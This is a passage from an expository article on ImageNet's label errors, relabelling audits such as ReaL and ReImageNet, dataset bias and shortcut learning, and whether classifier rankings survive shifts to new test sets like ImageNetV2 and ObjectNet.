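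Animals provide the clearest cases, because an expert can often tell which species a picture shows. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), ecologists checked the validation images of wild animals. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means any young fox, and 92% of the images in the class show young foxes of other species. Leaf beetles are a family of beetles, but about half of the images in that class are wrong, and most of the wrong ones show other beetles sitting on leaves. Black-footed ferrets are rare and nocturnal, so the search probably returned mostly pet ferrets, and workers who could not tell the difference accepted them. All but one or two of the 50 images show the wrong animal. In each of these classes the pictures fit the search words quite well, so a label taken from the search is better evidence of what the query was than of which animal is in the picture.

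Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images that each have a pixel-identical copy in the training set with a different label. Both labels may be correct if the image shows two things. But since the pixels are the same, the difference must come from how people collected the labels.

Models can learn these habits. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels for each of these pictures would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two strong models matched it 71% of the time, and Beyer and colleagues conclude that the models exploit biases in the labelling. Part of the difference may arise because a search for desktop computers tends to return pictures in which the computer is the main subject, so a model could match the label by naming the main subject,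 although Volkov and colleagues report that the original label often does not name the most prominent object.

### Audits from 2019 to 2022

Beyer and colleagues at Google Brain and DeepMind relabelled the whole validation set and called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They wanted people to compare candidate labels side by side, but nobody can compare 1,000 classes at once, so they used models to shortlist the labels. They chose six of 19 models, whose combined proposals included 97% of the labels that experts had accepted on a sample of 256 images. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without human review, which is risky if the models have learned the same mistakes. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure. A statistical method then combined their answers, using an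 estimate of how error-prone each person was. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote.

The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, with no acceptable label for the other 3,163. The original label is acceptable for 90.0% of the images that kept at least one label. If the images without a label also count as errors, the original labels are wrong for 15.7% of the validation set. Two of the models Beyer and colleagues tested matched the new labels slightly more often than the original labels did.

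Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten test sets of images, text and audio. Their method, confident learning, uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how often examples of each true class get each label, and from this the total number of wrong labels. It then flags that many examples, choosing those whose given label is least probable compared with the best alternative. For ImageNet, the estimate was 5,440. Five workers looked at each flagged image, and Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three of them chose the given label.

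Workers confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet, or 5.8%. The average across the ten datasets was 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of drawings. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the method did not flag. However, ImageNet's 2,916 errors include 597 images in which most workers saw both the given label and the proposed one. Those labels are correct but incomplete, and excluding them lowers ImageNet's figure to 4.6%.

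CIFAR-10 did much better, with 54 confirmed errors in 10,000 test images. For the same images, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) presents CIFAR-10H, a collection of human votes that preserves disagreement instead of settling it. Suppose that 30 of 50 people call a blurry picture a cat and 20 call it a dog. The soft label is then 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". A model that gives these classes probabilities $q_{\text{cat}}$ and $q_{\text{dog}}$ gets the penalty

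$$-0.6\ln q_{\text{cat}} - 0.4\ln q_{\text{dog}},$$

known as the cross-entropy. It comes to 0.67 for a model that matches the votes and 1.85 for one that is 99% sure of "cat". In the experiments, networks that received a final round of training on the human votes did best by this measure on a separate test set, even though that set had ordinary single labels. The votes seem to contain information that a single label throws away.

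Luccioni and Rolnick's audit shows that the measured error rate depends heavily on who checks the labels. They recruited 20 experts, each with at least graduate-level training in the relevant animals, to check 13,450 images from 269 classes. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong overall, with 7% wrong for birds and 27% for reptiles. They also found that 11.9% of the classes overlap with another class. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. Checking about a quarter of the validation set cost nearly $10,000.

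A class can have correct labels and still contain a skewed selection of images, which relabelling would not fix. Every picture in the class "jay" shows a jay, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species worldwide.

### ReImageNet

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague published new labels for all 50,000 validation images under the name ReImageNet. The seven annotators were not subject-matter experts, but the team trained them and stayed in touch with them throughout. They worked on groups of related classes so that they would see easily confused classes together.

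The annotators looked at each class's pictures before writing its definition. If the pictures did not fit the name, they usually changed the name. WordNet's "ear, spike", for example, refers to the grain-bearing part of a cereal plant, but most of the pictures show corn. The annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it. One model proposed up to five boxes per image and another listed its 20 top-ranked classes, and the annotators could accept, edit or ignore these suggestions. In a second round, which was still under way when the paper appeared, they checked their work against suggestions from multimodal language models.

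The rules changed repeatedly. At first the annotators had to mark every visible object. They were soon zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only from the surroundings, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The new rule was to mark whatever stands out at first sight. The team also had to decide what to do about toy guns and faces in mirrors, and introduced extra tags for such cases. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but now think this is impossible at ImageNet's scale because many problems become apparent only during annotation.

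| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, which the original label names | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows total 6,036 images, so about 12% of the images have a wrong label, including the 3.8% with no valid class. A third of the images (33.3%) have several valid labels, and the original label is correct for most of these. Volkov and colleagues treat overlapping classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" as equivalent, so these overlaps do not add to the errors. Only 57.4% of the images have a single valid label that matches the original one, which is what people usually expect of every image in a benchmark.

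Volkov and colleagues then scored ten models with the old and the new labels, leaving out the images with no valid class. Supervised models, which learned from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2 percentage points, while multimodal language models gained 5 to 6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Part of the gain comes from the change in scoring rather than from corrected errors, because the new scoring accepts any of several labels where the old one accepted only one. The annotators also saw suggestions from multimodal language models, which may have biased the new labels slightly towards such models' answers.

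A better explanation for the small gains of supervised models is probably that they learned some of the labelling errors in training. EVA-02, the strongest of them, scored 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones. It matched the old label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images, but gave a valid answer on only about 42,570 of the images whose old label is right. It must therefore have matched a wrong label on at least 1,370 images, a third of the 4,150 wrongly labelled images in this comparison. Some of these matches may be ordinary confusions between similar species, which people and models both make. But Beyer and colleagues expected the training labels to contain similar errors, since they came from the same procedure. A model that learns these errors gets credit for repeating them in the test. Corrected labels remove that credit, which offsets much of what the model gains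 elsewhere.

Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that all seven annotators have a European background and relied on online sources for plants and animals they did not know. If the annotators defined a class wrongly, every image labeled with that class is affected. The models' suggestions may also have influenced the annotators, and the training labels were not corrected. Volkov and colleagues warn that people may trust results from a cleaner benchmark too much, since better labels do not address how the images got into the dataset.

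### Hard images and wrong labels

When models do very well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from images that models get wrong. But models also get easy images wrong when the labels are wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Guo measured how much this matters. In the paper, a "failure screen" is a rule that keeps only the images on which certain models fail, and "survivors" are the images it keeps. Guo ran 103 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and used ReImageNet to check the survivors' labels.

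All 66 supervised models in the main analysis failed on the same 1,892 images. After removing images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about, Guo found that 61% of the remaining images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

Guo's 11.1% is lower than Volkov and colleagues' 12% because Guo set aside 1,088 unsure images, about 2% of the validation set. Guo counted 5,410 wrong labels among the other 48,912 images, while Volkov and colleagues counted 6,036 among all 50,000. If both used the same version of the labels, about 626 of the images that Guo set aside were in Volkov and colleagues' count of errors.

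A simple identity connects the share of wrong labels before and after a screen. Let $\pi$ be the share of all images with a wrong label, $c$ the fraction of those that survive, and $f$ the fraction of all images that survive. Out of $N$ images, $\pi c N$ are wrongly labelled survivors and $fN$ are survivors of any kind, so the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

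With $\theta = 0.61$, $\pi = 0.111$ and $f = 0.038$, this gives

$$c = \frac{0.61 \times 0.038}{0.111} \approx 0.21.$$

About 21% of the wrongly labelled images remain. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives $0.39 \times 0.038 / 0.889$, or about 1.7%, so a wrong label makes an image roughly twelve times as likely to remain. Most wrongly labelled images still drop out, because at least one of the 66 models predicts the incorrect recorded label.

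The share of wrong labels rises as the screen gets stricter. A single older network, ResNet-50, misses about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. On average, the share rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images left halves. Guo's curve predicted the results for new groups of models on the same images to within 2.4 points on average, but it was less accurate on other images. For ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set, it predicted 46% wrong labels among the images that all 66 models miss, while the measured share was 67%.

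Even when a dataset has few wrong labels, they can make up much of what a strict screen finds. By the votes in CIFAR-10H, only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, or about 80 images. One of Guo's strictest screens left 13 images, and 7 of them had wrong labels. The models used for that screen make so few real mistakes that little else remained.

This affects some published benchmarks much more than others. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) collects images that a CLIP model could not classify in 324 attempts, each with a different crop. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo found most of those in ReImageNet. For 32% of the images Guo found, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong, even though the benchmark's makers had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels.

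These errors hardly change which models rank highest. Guo rescored the models on the ImageNet half, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture and leaving out pictures with no valid class. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for about a quarter of the answers previously marked wrong, but lost credit for about an eighth of those previously marked right, which had matched wrong labels. Kendall's $\tau$ between the old and new rankings of the 103 models was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. Ignoring ties, about 96% of pairs of models therefore stayed in the same order. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

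Selecting images that classifiers get wrong does not always select for wrong labels, as ImageNet-A shows. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced it as a set of unmodified photographs that mislead many classifiers, chosen by removing the ones that are easy to classify. Guo had one volunteer check 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 140 and judged 10% of those labels wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%), no more than in ImageNet as a whole. This evidence is weak because it comes from one volunteer, who missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control test. If all 60 undecided images had wrong labels, 37% of the 200 labels would be wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimate from the answers of two strong models that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, which is compatible with Guo's 10%.

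The rate may be low partly because ImageNet-A uses only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and models in the screen could choose only among those. They could not mistake an object for something in the other 800 classes. When Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet's validation images from these 200 classes, 2.3% survived, and 24% of the survivors had wrong labels. With all 1,000 answers allowed, 6.9% survived, and a similar share of them, 28%, had wrong labels. By the identity above, the restriction cut the survival rate from about 30% to 9% for wrongly labelled images and from about 5% to 2% for correctly labelled ones.

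But 24% is still well above the 10% in the published ImageNet-A. After the screen, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the remaining errors. Benchmark builders can evidently keep out most wrong labels by checking the images that models get wrong before calling those images hard.

### Whether a final correct labelling exists

ReaL and ReImageNet both relabel the whole validation set, so comparing them tests whether careful relabelling efforts agree. Guo compared their assessments of the original labels for the 48,912 images that had a definite annotation.

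| | Right according to ReaL | Wrong according to ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong according to ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

The two relabelings agree on 86% of the images. Because most labels are right, two relabelings that assigned the same numbers of "right" and "wrong" verdicts at random would agree on about 77%. Of the 9,858 images whose label at least one relabeling rejects, both reject only 31%. The two are also not fully independent, because people in both projects saw suggestions from models. Kisel and colleagues had found similar disagreement among earlier studies. Of the validation images, 57.2% had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the set.

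Much of the disagreement comes from different labeling rules. ReaL's raters could accept only labels that a model had proposed, whereas ReImageNet's annotators could label any object that stood out. Volkov and colleagues found several labels on 14.9% of the images in ReaL and 33.3% in ReImageNet. Someone has to judge whether an object stands out enough to deserve a label, because no instrument can measure this.

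Whether a label is correct also depends on how its class is defined. According to Kisel and colleagues, all 50 validation images in the class "canoe" show kayaks, for which ImageNet has no class. All 50 labels are therefore wrong, but renaming the class "kayak" makes them correct. The new name also raised the accuracy of OpenCLIP, a model that works from class names, from 48% to 100% on these images. ImageNet's definitions were often too vague to settle such cases.

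Even when the labels are perfectly defined, a photograph may not show which one is correct. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues identified the snake as a sidewinder, a species that looks nearly the same to a non-expert. They confirmed this with information from outside the image, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. In two other photographs, people have white cream on their skin. The annotators decided that one shows face paint and the other sunscreen, because the first has a festival in the background and the second has a beach, but they admit that either label could fit both.

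Rozumnyi and colleagues, who include members of the ReImageNet team, re-examined 2,597 images for which ReImageNet's annotators had either been uncertain or found no valid class. This is more than the 1,886 in the table above, perhaps because the annotation was still changing. Two people examined each image with the help of model descriptions and reverse image search, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found a valid class for 962 images, established that 655 showed something outside ImageNet's classes, and could not settle on an answer for the remaining 980. If the rest of ReImageNet is right, the share of validation images with no valid class is therefore between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how many of those 980 have one, instead of 3.8%.

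## How datasets can be told apart by their images

Better labels do not change which images got into a dataset, and that selection is hard to check directly. Torralba and Efros (2011) point out in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that measuring how far a dataset departs from the visual world would require a sample of that world, which would be another dataset and might also be biased. Two datasets can still be compared with each other by training a classifier on images from both to name the dataset each image came from, then testing it on images it has not seen. If it reliably does better than guessing, the two datasets do not sample the same population in the same way.

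### How to read the accuracy

Suppose that 90% of the car pictures in dataset A are frontal views, against 50% in dataset B, and that the datasets are otherwise alike. The best strategy is to answer "A" for frontal views and "B" for all others. This is right for 90% of A's pictures and 50% of B's, or 70% overall, where guessing would get 50%. In general, with equally many images from each dataset, the best possible accuracy is

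$$a^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_x \left|p_A(x) - p_B(x)\right|.$$

Apart from luck in the choice of test images, no classifier can beat $a^*$. An accuracy of 70% therefore shows that the sum is at least 0.8. An accuracy of 50% shows only that the sum is at least zero, which is always true, so the datasets may match or the classifier may be too weak to find the difference. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained the same type of network several times to tell the same three datasets apart. It classified 43.2% of images correctly when trained on 10,000 images per dataset, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and 84.7% when trained on a million per dataset with random cropping and other alterations.

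High accuracy in telling two datasets apart does not show which is closer to the world. Suppose 90% of the images in dataset A are frontal views, compared with 50% in dataset B. A is the skewed dataset if half of all views in the population are frontal, and B is if 90% are, but a classifier that uses only this difference gets 70% in both cases, given equal numbers of images from each dataset. When both datasets draw on the same population, the population cancels out of the ratio of their distributions, leaving only the ratio of their selection functions. The test therefore misses any bias that the datasets share. If both came from search engines that favour centred objects, the centring would not help a classifier tell them apart.

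### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros presented the test as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, including Tiny Images, which Torralba had helped build, and ImageNet, and trained a simple classifier on summary features of the images. It identified the right dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still improving as they added training images.

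Some of these datasets were built for different purposes, such as collecting street scenes or single objects, which would make them easy to tell apart. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped out of the images of five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often partly hid the cars in LabelMe.

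These differences affected how useful the datasets were for training. Torralba and Efros trained models on each of six datasets to find pictures containing cars, then tested each model on all six. They measured average precision, which is highest when a model ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The mean was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they didn't. Every test set counts equally in both means, so easy test sets do not explain the gap. In another experiment, on locating cars within pictures, it took about four LabelMe training examples to match one PASCAL VOC example when the model was tested on PASCAL VOC.

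### Three large web collections

Liu and He repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using much larger and supposedly more diverse datasets. Their main experiment used YFCC, with 100 million Flickr images; CC, with 12 million image-text pairs from the web; and DataComp, with a billion pairs from Common Crawl. The network judged each test image on its own and got 84.7% right. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked.

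To see what memorisation would look like, Liu and He drew three random "pseudo-datasets" from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 unaltered images in each, the network learned the training images perfectly but classified about 33% of unseen images correctly. With 100,000 in each, it failed to learn even the training images. On the real datasets, more training images improved accuracy on unseen ones, so the network must have found patterns shared by images within each dataset.

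Liu and He also tested every combination of three datasets from a pool of six, adding LAION, ImageNet and WIT, a collection from Wikipedia. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of the 20 combinations. The other four are the ones that include both DataComp and LAION, whose makers both started from Common Crawl and filtered its image-text pairs with CLIP. If these two datasets were identical and the third were perfectly recognisable, the best possible accuracy would be 66.7%. The four results range from 62.8% to 72.1%, so DataComp and LAION differ, but much less than most of the other datasets. Similar ways of collecting images seem to produce similar datasets.

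### What gives a dataset away

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) tested which properties of images let a classifier tell datasets apart. Zeng, Yin and Liu removed different kinds of information from images in YFCC, CC and DataComp, and each time trained a new classifier on what was left. On the original images, their network reached 82.0% accuracy after a shorter training run than Liu and He's.

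| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail and texture only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of which kind of object is where | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
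| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

These kinds of information overlap, since the outline of an elephant also shows that the picture contains an elephant. The table therefore can't divide the accuracy into separate shares for shape, content, colour and texture.

The datasets' content differs in ways that fit their origins. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, which Flickr users like to photograph. DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds, and fewer kinds of object per image. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because DataComp's makers kept images that resembled ImageNet's. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each dataset, a classifier could also tell which generator had made an image 77.6% of the time.

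Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the accuracy in such tests comes from the size of the original image files. Networks usually need all their input images to be the same size, and shrinking a large picture leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. To rule out image content as an explanation, they gave meaningless computer-generated textures to three networks they had trained to recognise YFCC, CC and DataComp. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned at most 260 to DataComp and about half to CC.

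Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a network trained to give an image the same vector however it is cropped or resized, and sorted the vectors into three clusters without using the dataset names. The best matching of clusters to datasets was right for only 46.95% of the images. As a check, they mixed DataComp images with enlarged copies of the same images. Clustering could not separate the originals from the copies (50.01%), while a network trained on the labels reached 95.36%. They conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than earlier work suggested.

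This conclusion probably goes too far. Clustering groups images by their largest differences, such as people versus landscapes, and two datasets can differ in content in smaller ways. Zeng and colleagues' captions are better evidence, because they contain no pixels and the datasets could still be told apart from them with 63.8% accuracy, or 66.1% when the captions were a paragraph long. Some traces of the file might affect a caption indirectly. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the vectors of widely used image networks reflect JPEG compression and camera model as well as content. But such traces seem unlikely to change captions enough to explain an accuracy 30 points above guessing. Content alone probably allows an accuracy of around 65%, and the traces probably explain much of the rest.

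Curated datasets can also be told apart by their images. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four medical datasets, converted them to the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the corners where markings from the machine often appear. A network still named the right dataset 99.28% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With the pixels shuffled, which leaves only the mix of light and dark, it was right 62.5% of the time. Brightness and texture clearly matter, but anatomical structure cannot be irrelevant, because a network that saw only the outlines of the organs was right 88.6% of the time. Dack and Dai nevertheless conclude that brightness and texture drive the result and that structure is largely irrelevant.

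### From signature to shortcut

Regularities in a dataset are most harmful when they predict the label a model is supposed to learn. Torralba and Efros give the example of boats, which people nearly always photograph on water. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show a boat, and water appears in 95% of these and 5% of the others. A model that labels a picture "boat" whenever it detects water is then right 95% of the time without having learned what a boat looks like. A feature used this way is called a shortcut. The model will do well on test images from the same dataset but fail on a boat parked in a driveway. Torralba and Efros recommend training on many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

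Mixing datasets can create a shortcut if the source of an image predicts its label. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find suspicious breast X-rays from a Canadian screening programme. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random suspicious image above a random normal one, was 0.737. They then added only abnormal cases from two other datasets to the training images. On the same Canadian test images, the AUC fell to 0.644 with one dataset, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. A separate classifier could identify an image's source almost perfectly, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to detect the source instead of the disease.

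One of their results fits this explanation poorly. They also tested the models on sets in which all the normal images were Canadian but some of the abnormal images came from the added datasets. A model that relied on the source should have classified those abnormal images very easily, but the AUC was at most 0.653. The extra data clearly hurt performance on the Canadian images, but the reason remains uncertain.

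### ObjectNet

Background and viewpoint can also become shortcuts. Online photographs of chairs mostly show them upright, in a room and from a familiar angle, so a model may learn to rely on these cues. To make these cues unreliable in the *ObjectNet* test set, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and randomly assigned each photograph a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. A box outlined on the participant's phone screen showed how to position the object. With two exceptions, participants saw the object's name but no picture, so that they would not look for a typical example. Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 kinds of object.

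They tested six leading models from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 classes that the two datasets share. The models performed 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet's own images of these classes. One, ResNet-152, got only 29% right. Seven people averaged about 95% in a preliminary test, so the photographs were not too hard to recognise.

ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in its cameras, lighting and choice of objects, so the random positions may not explain the whole drop. Barbu and colleagues examined this by retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of ObjectNet's images. Eight images per class raised the model's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. If the main problem had been unfamiliar cameras or lighting, a few examples would probably have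 helped more.

Their estimates for the individual factors are less convincing. For each class, they ranked the rooms, angles and rotations from best to worst, then averaged over the classes. The best and worst settings differed by about 15% for rooms and angles and 20% for rotations. But ranking settings by their results produces a gap even when all the settings are equally difficult. With about 40 photographs per class and room, and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. The overall drop does not depend on this ranking.

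ObjectNet's photographs, such as one of a chair upside down in a washroom, are not typical of everyday life, so the size of the drop in accuracy does not predict how a model would perform in a particular product. But Barbu and colleagues chose the probability of each room, angle and rotation, and recorded the setting assigned to each photograph. Someone who knows how often these settings occur in their own application could reweight the results, although the rejected photographs and imprecise posing would make the correction approximate.

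## Whether rankings of models survive unknown statistics

Models trained on ImageNet do 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet, and Shirali and Hardt found drops of 5 to 12 points on LAIONet, so an ImageNet score predicts accuracy on other datasets poorly. But many researchers only want to know which of two models is better. Moritz Hardt defends this use of benchmarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He accepts most of the usual criticisms and agrees that accuracy figures change even between similar datasets, but he argues that the models keep the same order. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

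Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* makes a similar distinction. A developer needs a compass, which shows whether a change to the system is an improvement. A regulator needs a certificate that the system is good enough to use, which requires the absolute level to be meaningful. Koyejo warns that a ranking can survive some kinds of change and not others, so people have to check each kind separately.

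In the earlier car example, frontal views made up 90% of the test set but only half of the population, and the model recognised 95% of frontal views and 60% of the others. Suppose a second model recognises 97% and 70%. It scores higher than the first both on the test set (94.3% against 91.5%) and in the population (83.5% against 77.5%). No mix of views could reverse this order, because the second model is better on both kinds. A third model that recognises 92% and 75% scores lower than the first on the test set (90.3%) but higher in the population (83.5%). The defence of scraped benchmarks therefore depends on better models being better on nearly every kind of image.

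Whether a ranking of models holds on new data is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how the data change. The ranking might hold for new images of the same classes collected in the same way, for entirely different classes, or for different kinds of image, such as drone footage instead of web photographs. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

### New images of the same classes

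Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the collection of ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for images uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in ImageNet. They then picked ten new images per class to match that distribution and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand. This produced the main version of ImageNetV2, with 10,000 images.

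Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The table lists some of the networks tested, with AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom in 2012, at the bottom.

| Network | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
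| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet's score fell by 10.7 points and AlexNet's by 12.5. These are large errors in the individual scores, but they are nearly equal, so the gap between the networks changed by only 1.8 points, from 26.4 to 28.2. A 1.8-point change can't reverse a 26-point lead, but it can easily reverse the order of PNASNet and NASNet, which are 0.4 points apart.

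Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the original images went with about 1.11 extra points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the matching gain on a new test set was about 1.69 points. These results are evidence against one suspected cause of the drop, overfitting to the test set. Researchers had compared models on the same 50,000 images for years and may have kept changes that happened to suit those images. If so, later models should have gained less on new images than on old ones. Recht and colleagues note that overfitting could still account for an equal drop in all models, since that would not change the slope.

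They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. Two other versions of ImageNetV2, with stricter rules for choosing among the same candidates, support this. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the matched version, 3.2 points below with images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above with the ten most-selected images in each class. The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range across nearly all the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

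Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. To find fair coins that match the rigged ones, someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes, with the same record as a rigged coin, but it will still land tails half the time in later flips.

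Ten workers' votes are also a noisy measurement. Most Flickr candidates are worse examples of their class than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a similar check. A candidate that seven of ten workers select is therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet image with the same vote. In Engstrom and colleagues' simple model of the process, with $n$ workers per image, the selection frequencies in the new dataset follow the mixture

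$$\frac{n}{n+k}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,p_{\text{Flickr}},$$

where $k$ is larger the less the images differ in their true selection frequencies. With $k=4$, as in one case they plot, ten workers give a dataset that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the second share falls to 9%.

They then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new votes cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Correcting for the noise remaining in 40 votes reduced it further, to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. This last figure depends on the curves they fitted to the votes, but they also found the bias in Recht and colleagues' original data, where using five workers per image instead of ten increased the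 drop from 12 to 14 points.

The reanalysis gives reason to distrust absolute scores, because a careful team missed a bias of about eight points in a dataset it had built itself. The order of the models holds, with the corrected accuracies still close to a straight line. The slope is now 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer clearly gain more on new images than on the original ones, though there is still no sign that they gain less.

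Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall without changing order. Suppose each network $j$ has a skill $s_j$, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the network's accuracy is

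$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

A harder test set has a higher $\mu$, which lowers every score, but the more skilled network always stays ahead. With $\sigma=1$ and $\mu=0$, networks with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 76.0% and 63.8%. If $\mu$ rises to 0.5, they score 63.8% and 50.0%. The gap grows from 12.2 to 13.8 points, so a harder test can by itself produce a slope above 1. Recht and colleagues do not present this as the true explanation. This explanation assumes that all networks find the same images hard, which is much more plausible for networks that learned from the same photographs.

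Deliberately difficult images give a similar result. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (November 2026) looks for the pairing of objects with backgrounds that lowers accuracy most. It reports that average accuracy fell from 49.8% with random pairings to 42.4% with the hardest one, and by a similar amount on new images. The networks that were weakest on ImageNet lost the most accuracy, and no reliable lead of one classifier over another was reversed.

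### New classes and noisy labels

The networks in these tests had all learned from ImageNet, and researchers had often designed them for it. Perhaps another dataset would have favoured other designs. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this with a dataset that has ImageNet's size, 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and differs from it in most other ways. (This is the same Hardt, so the defence and some of its best evidence have an author in common.)

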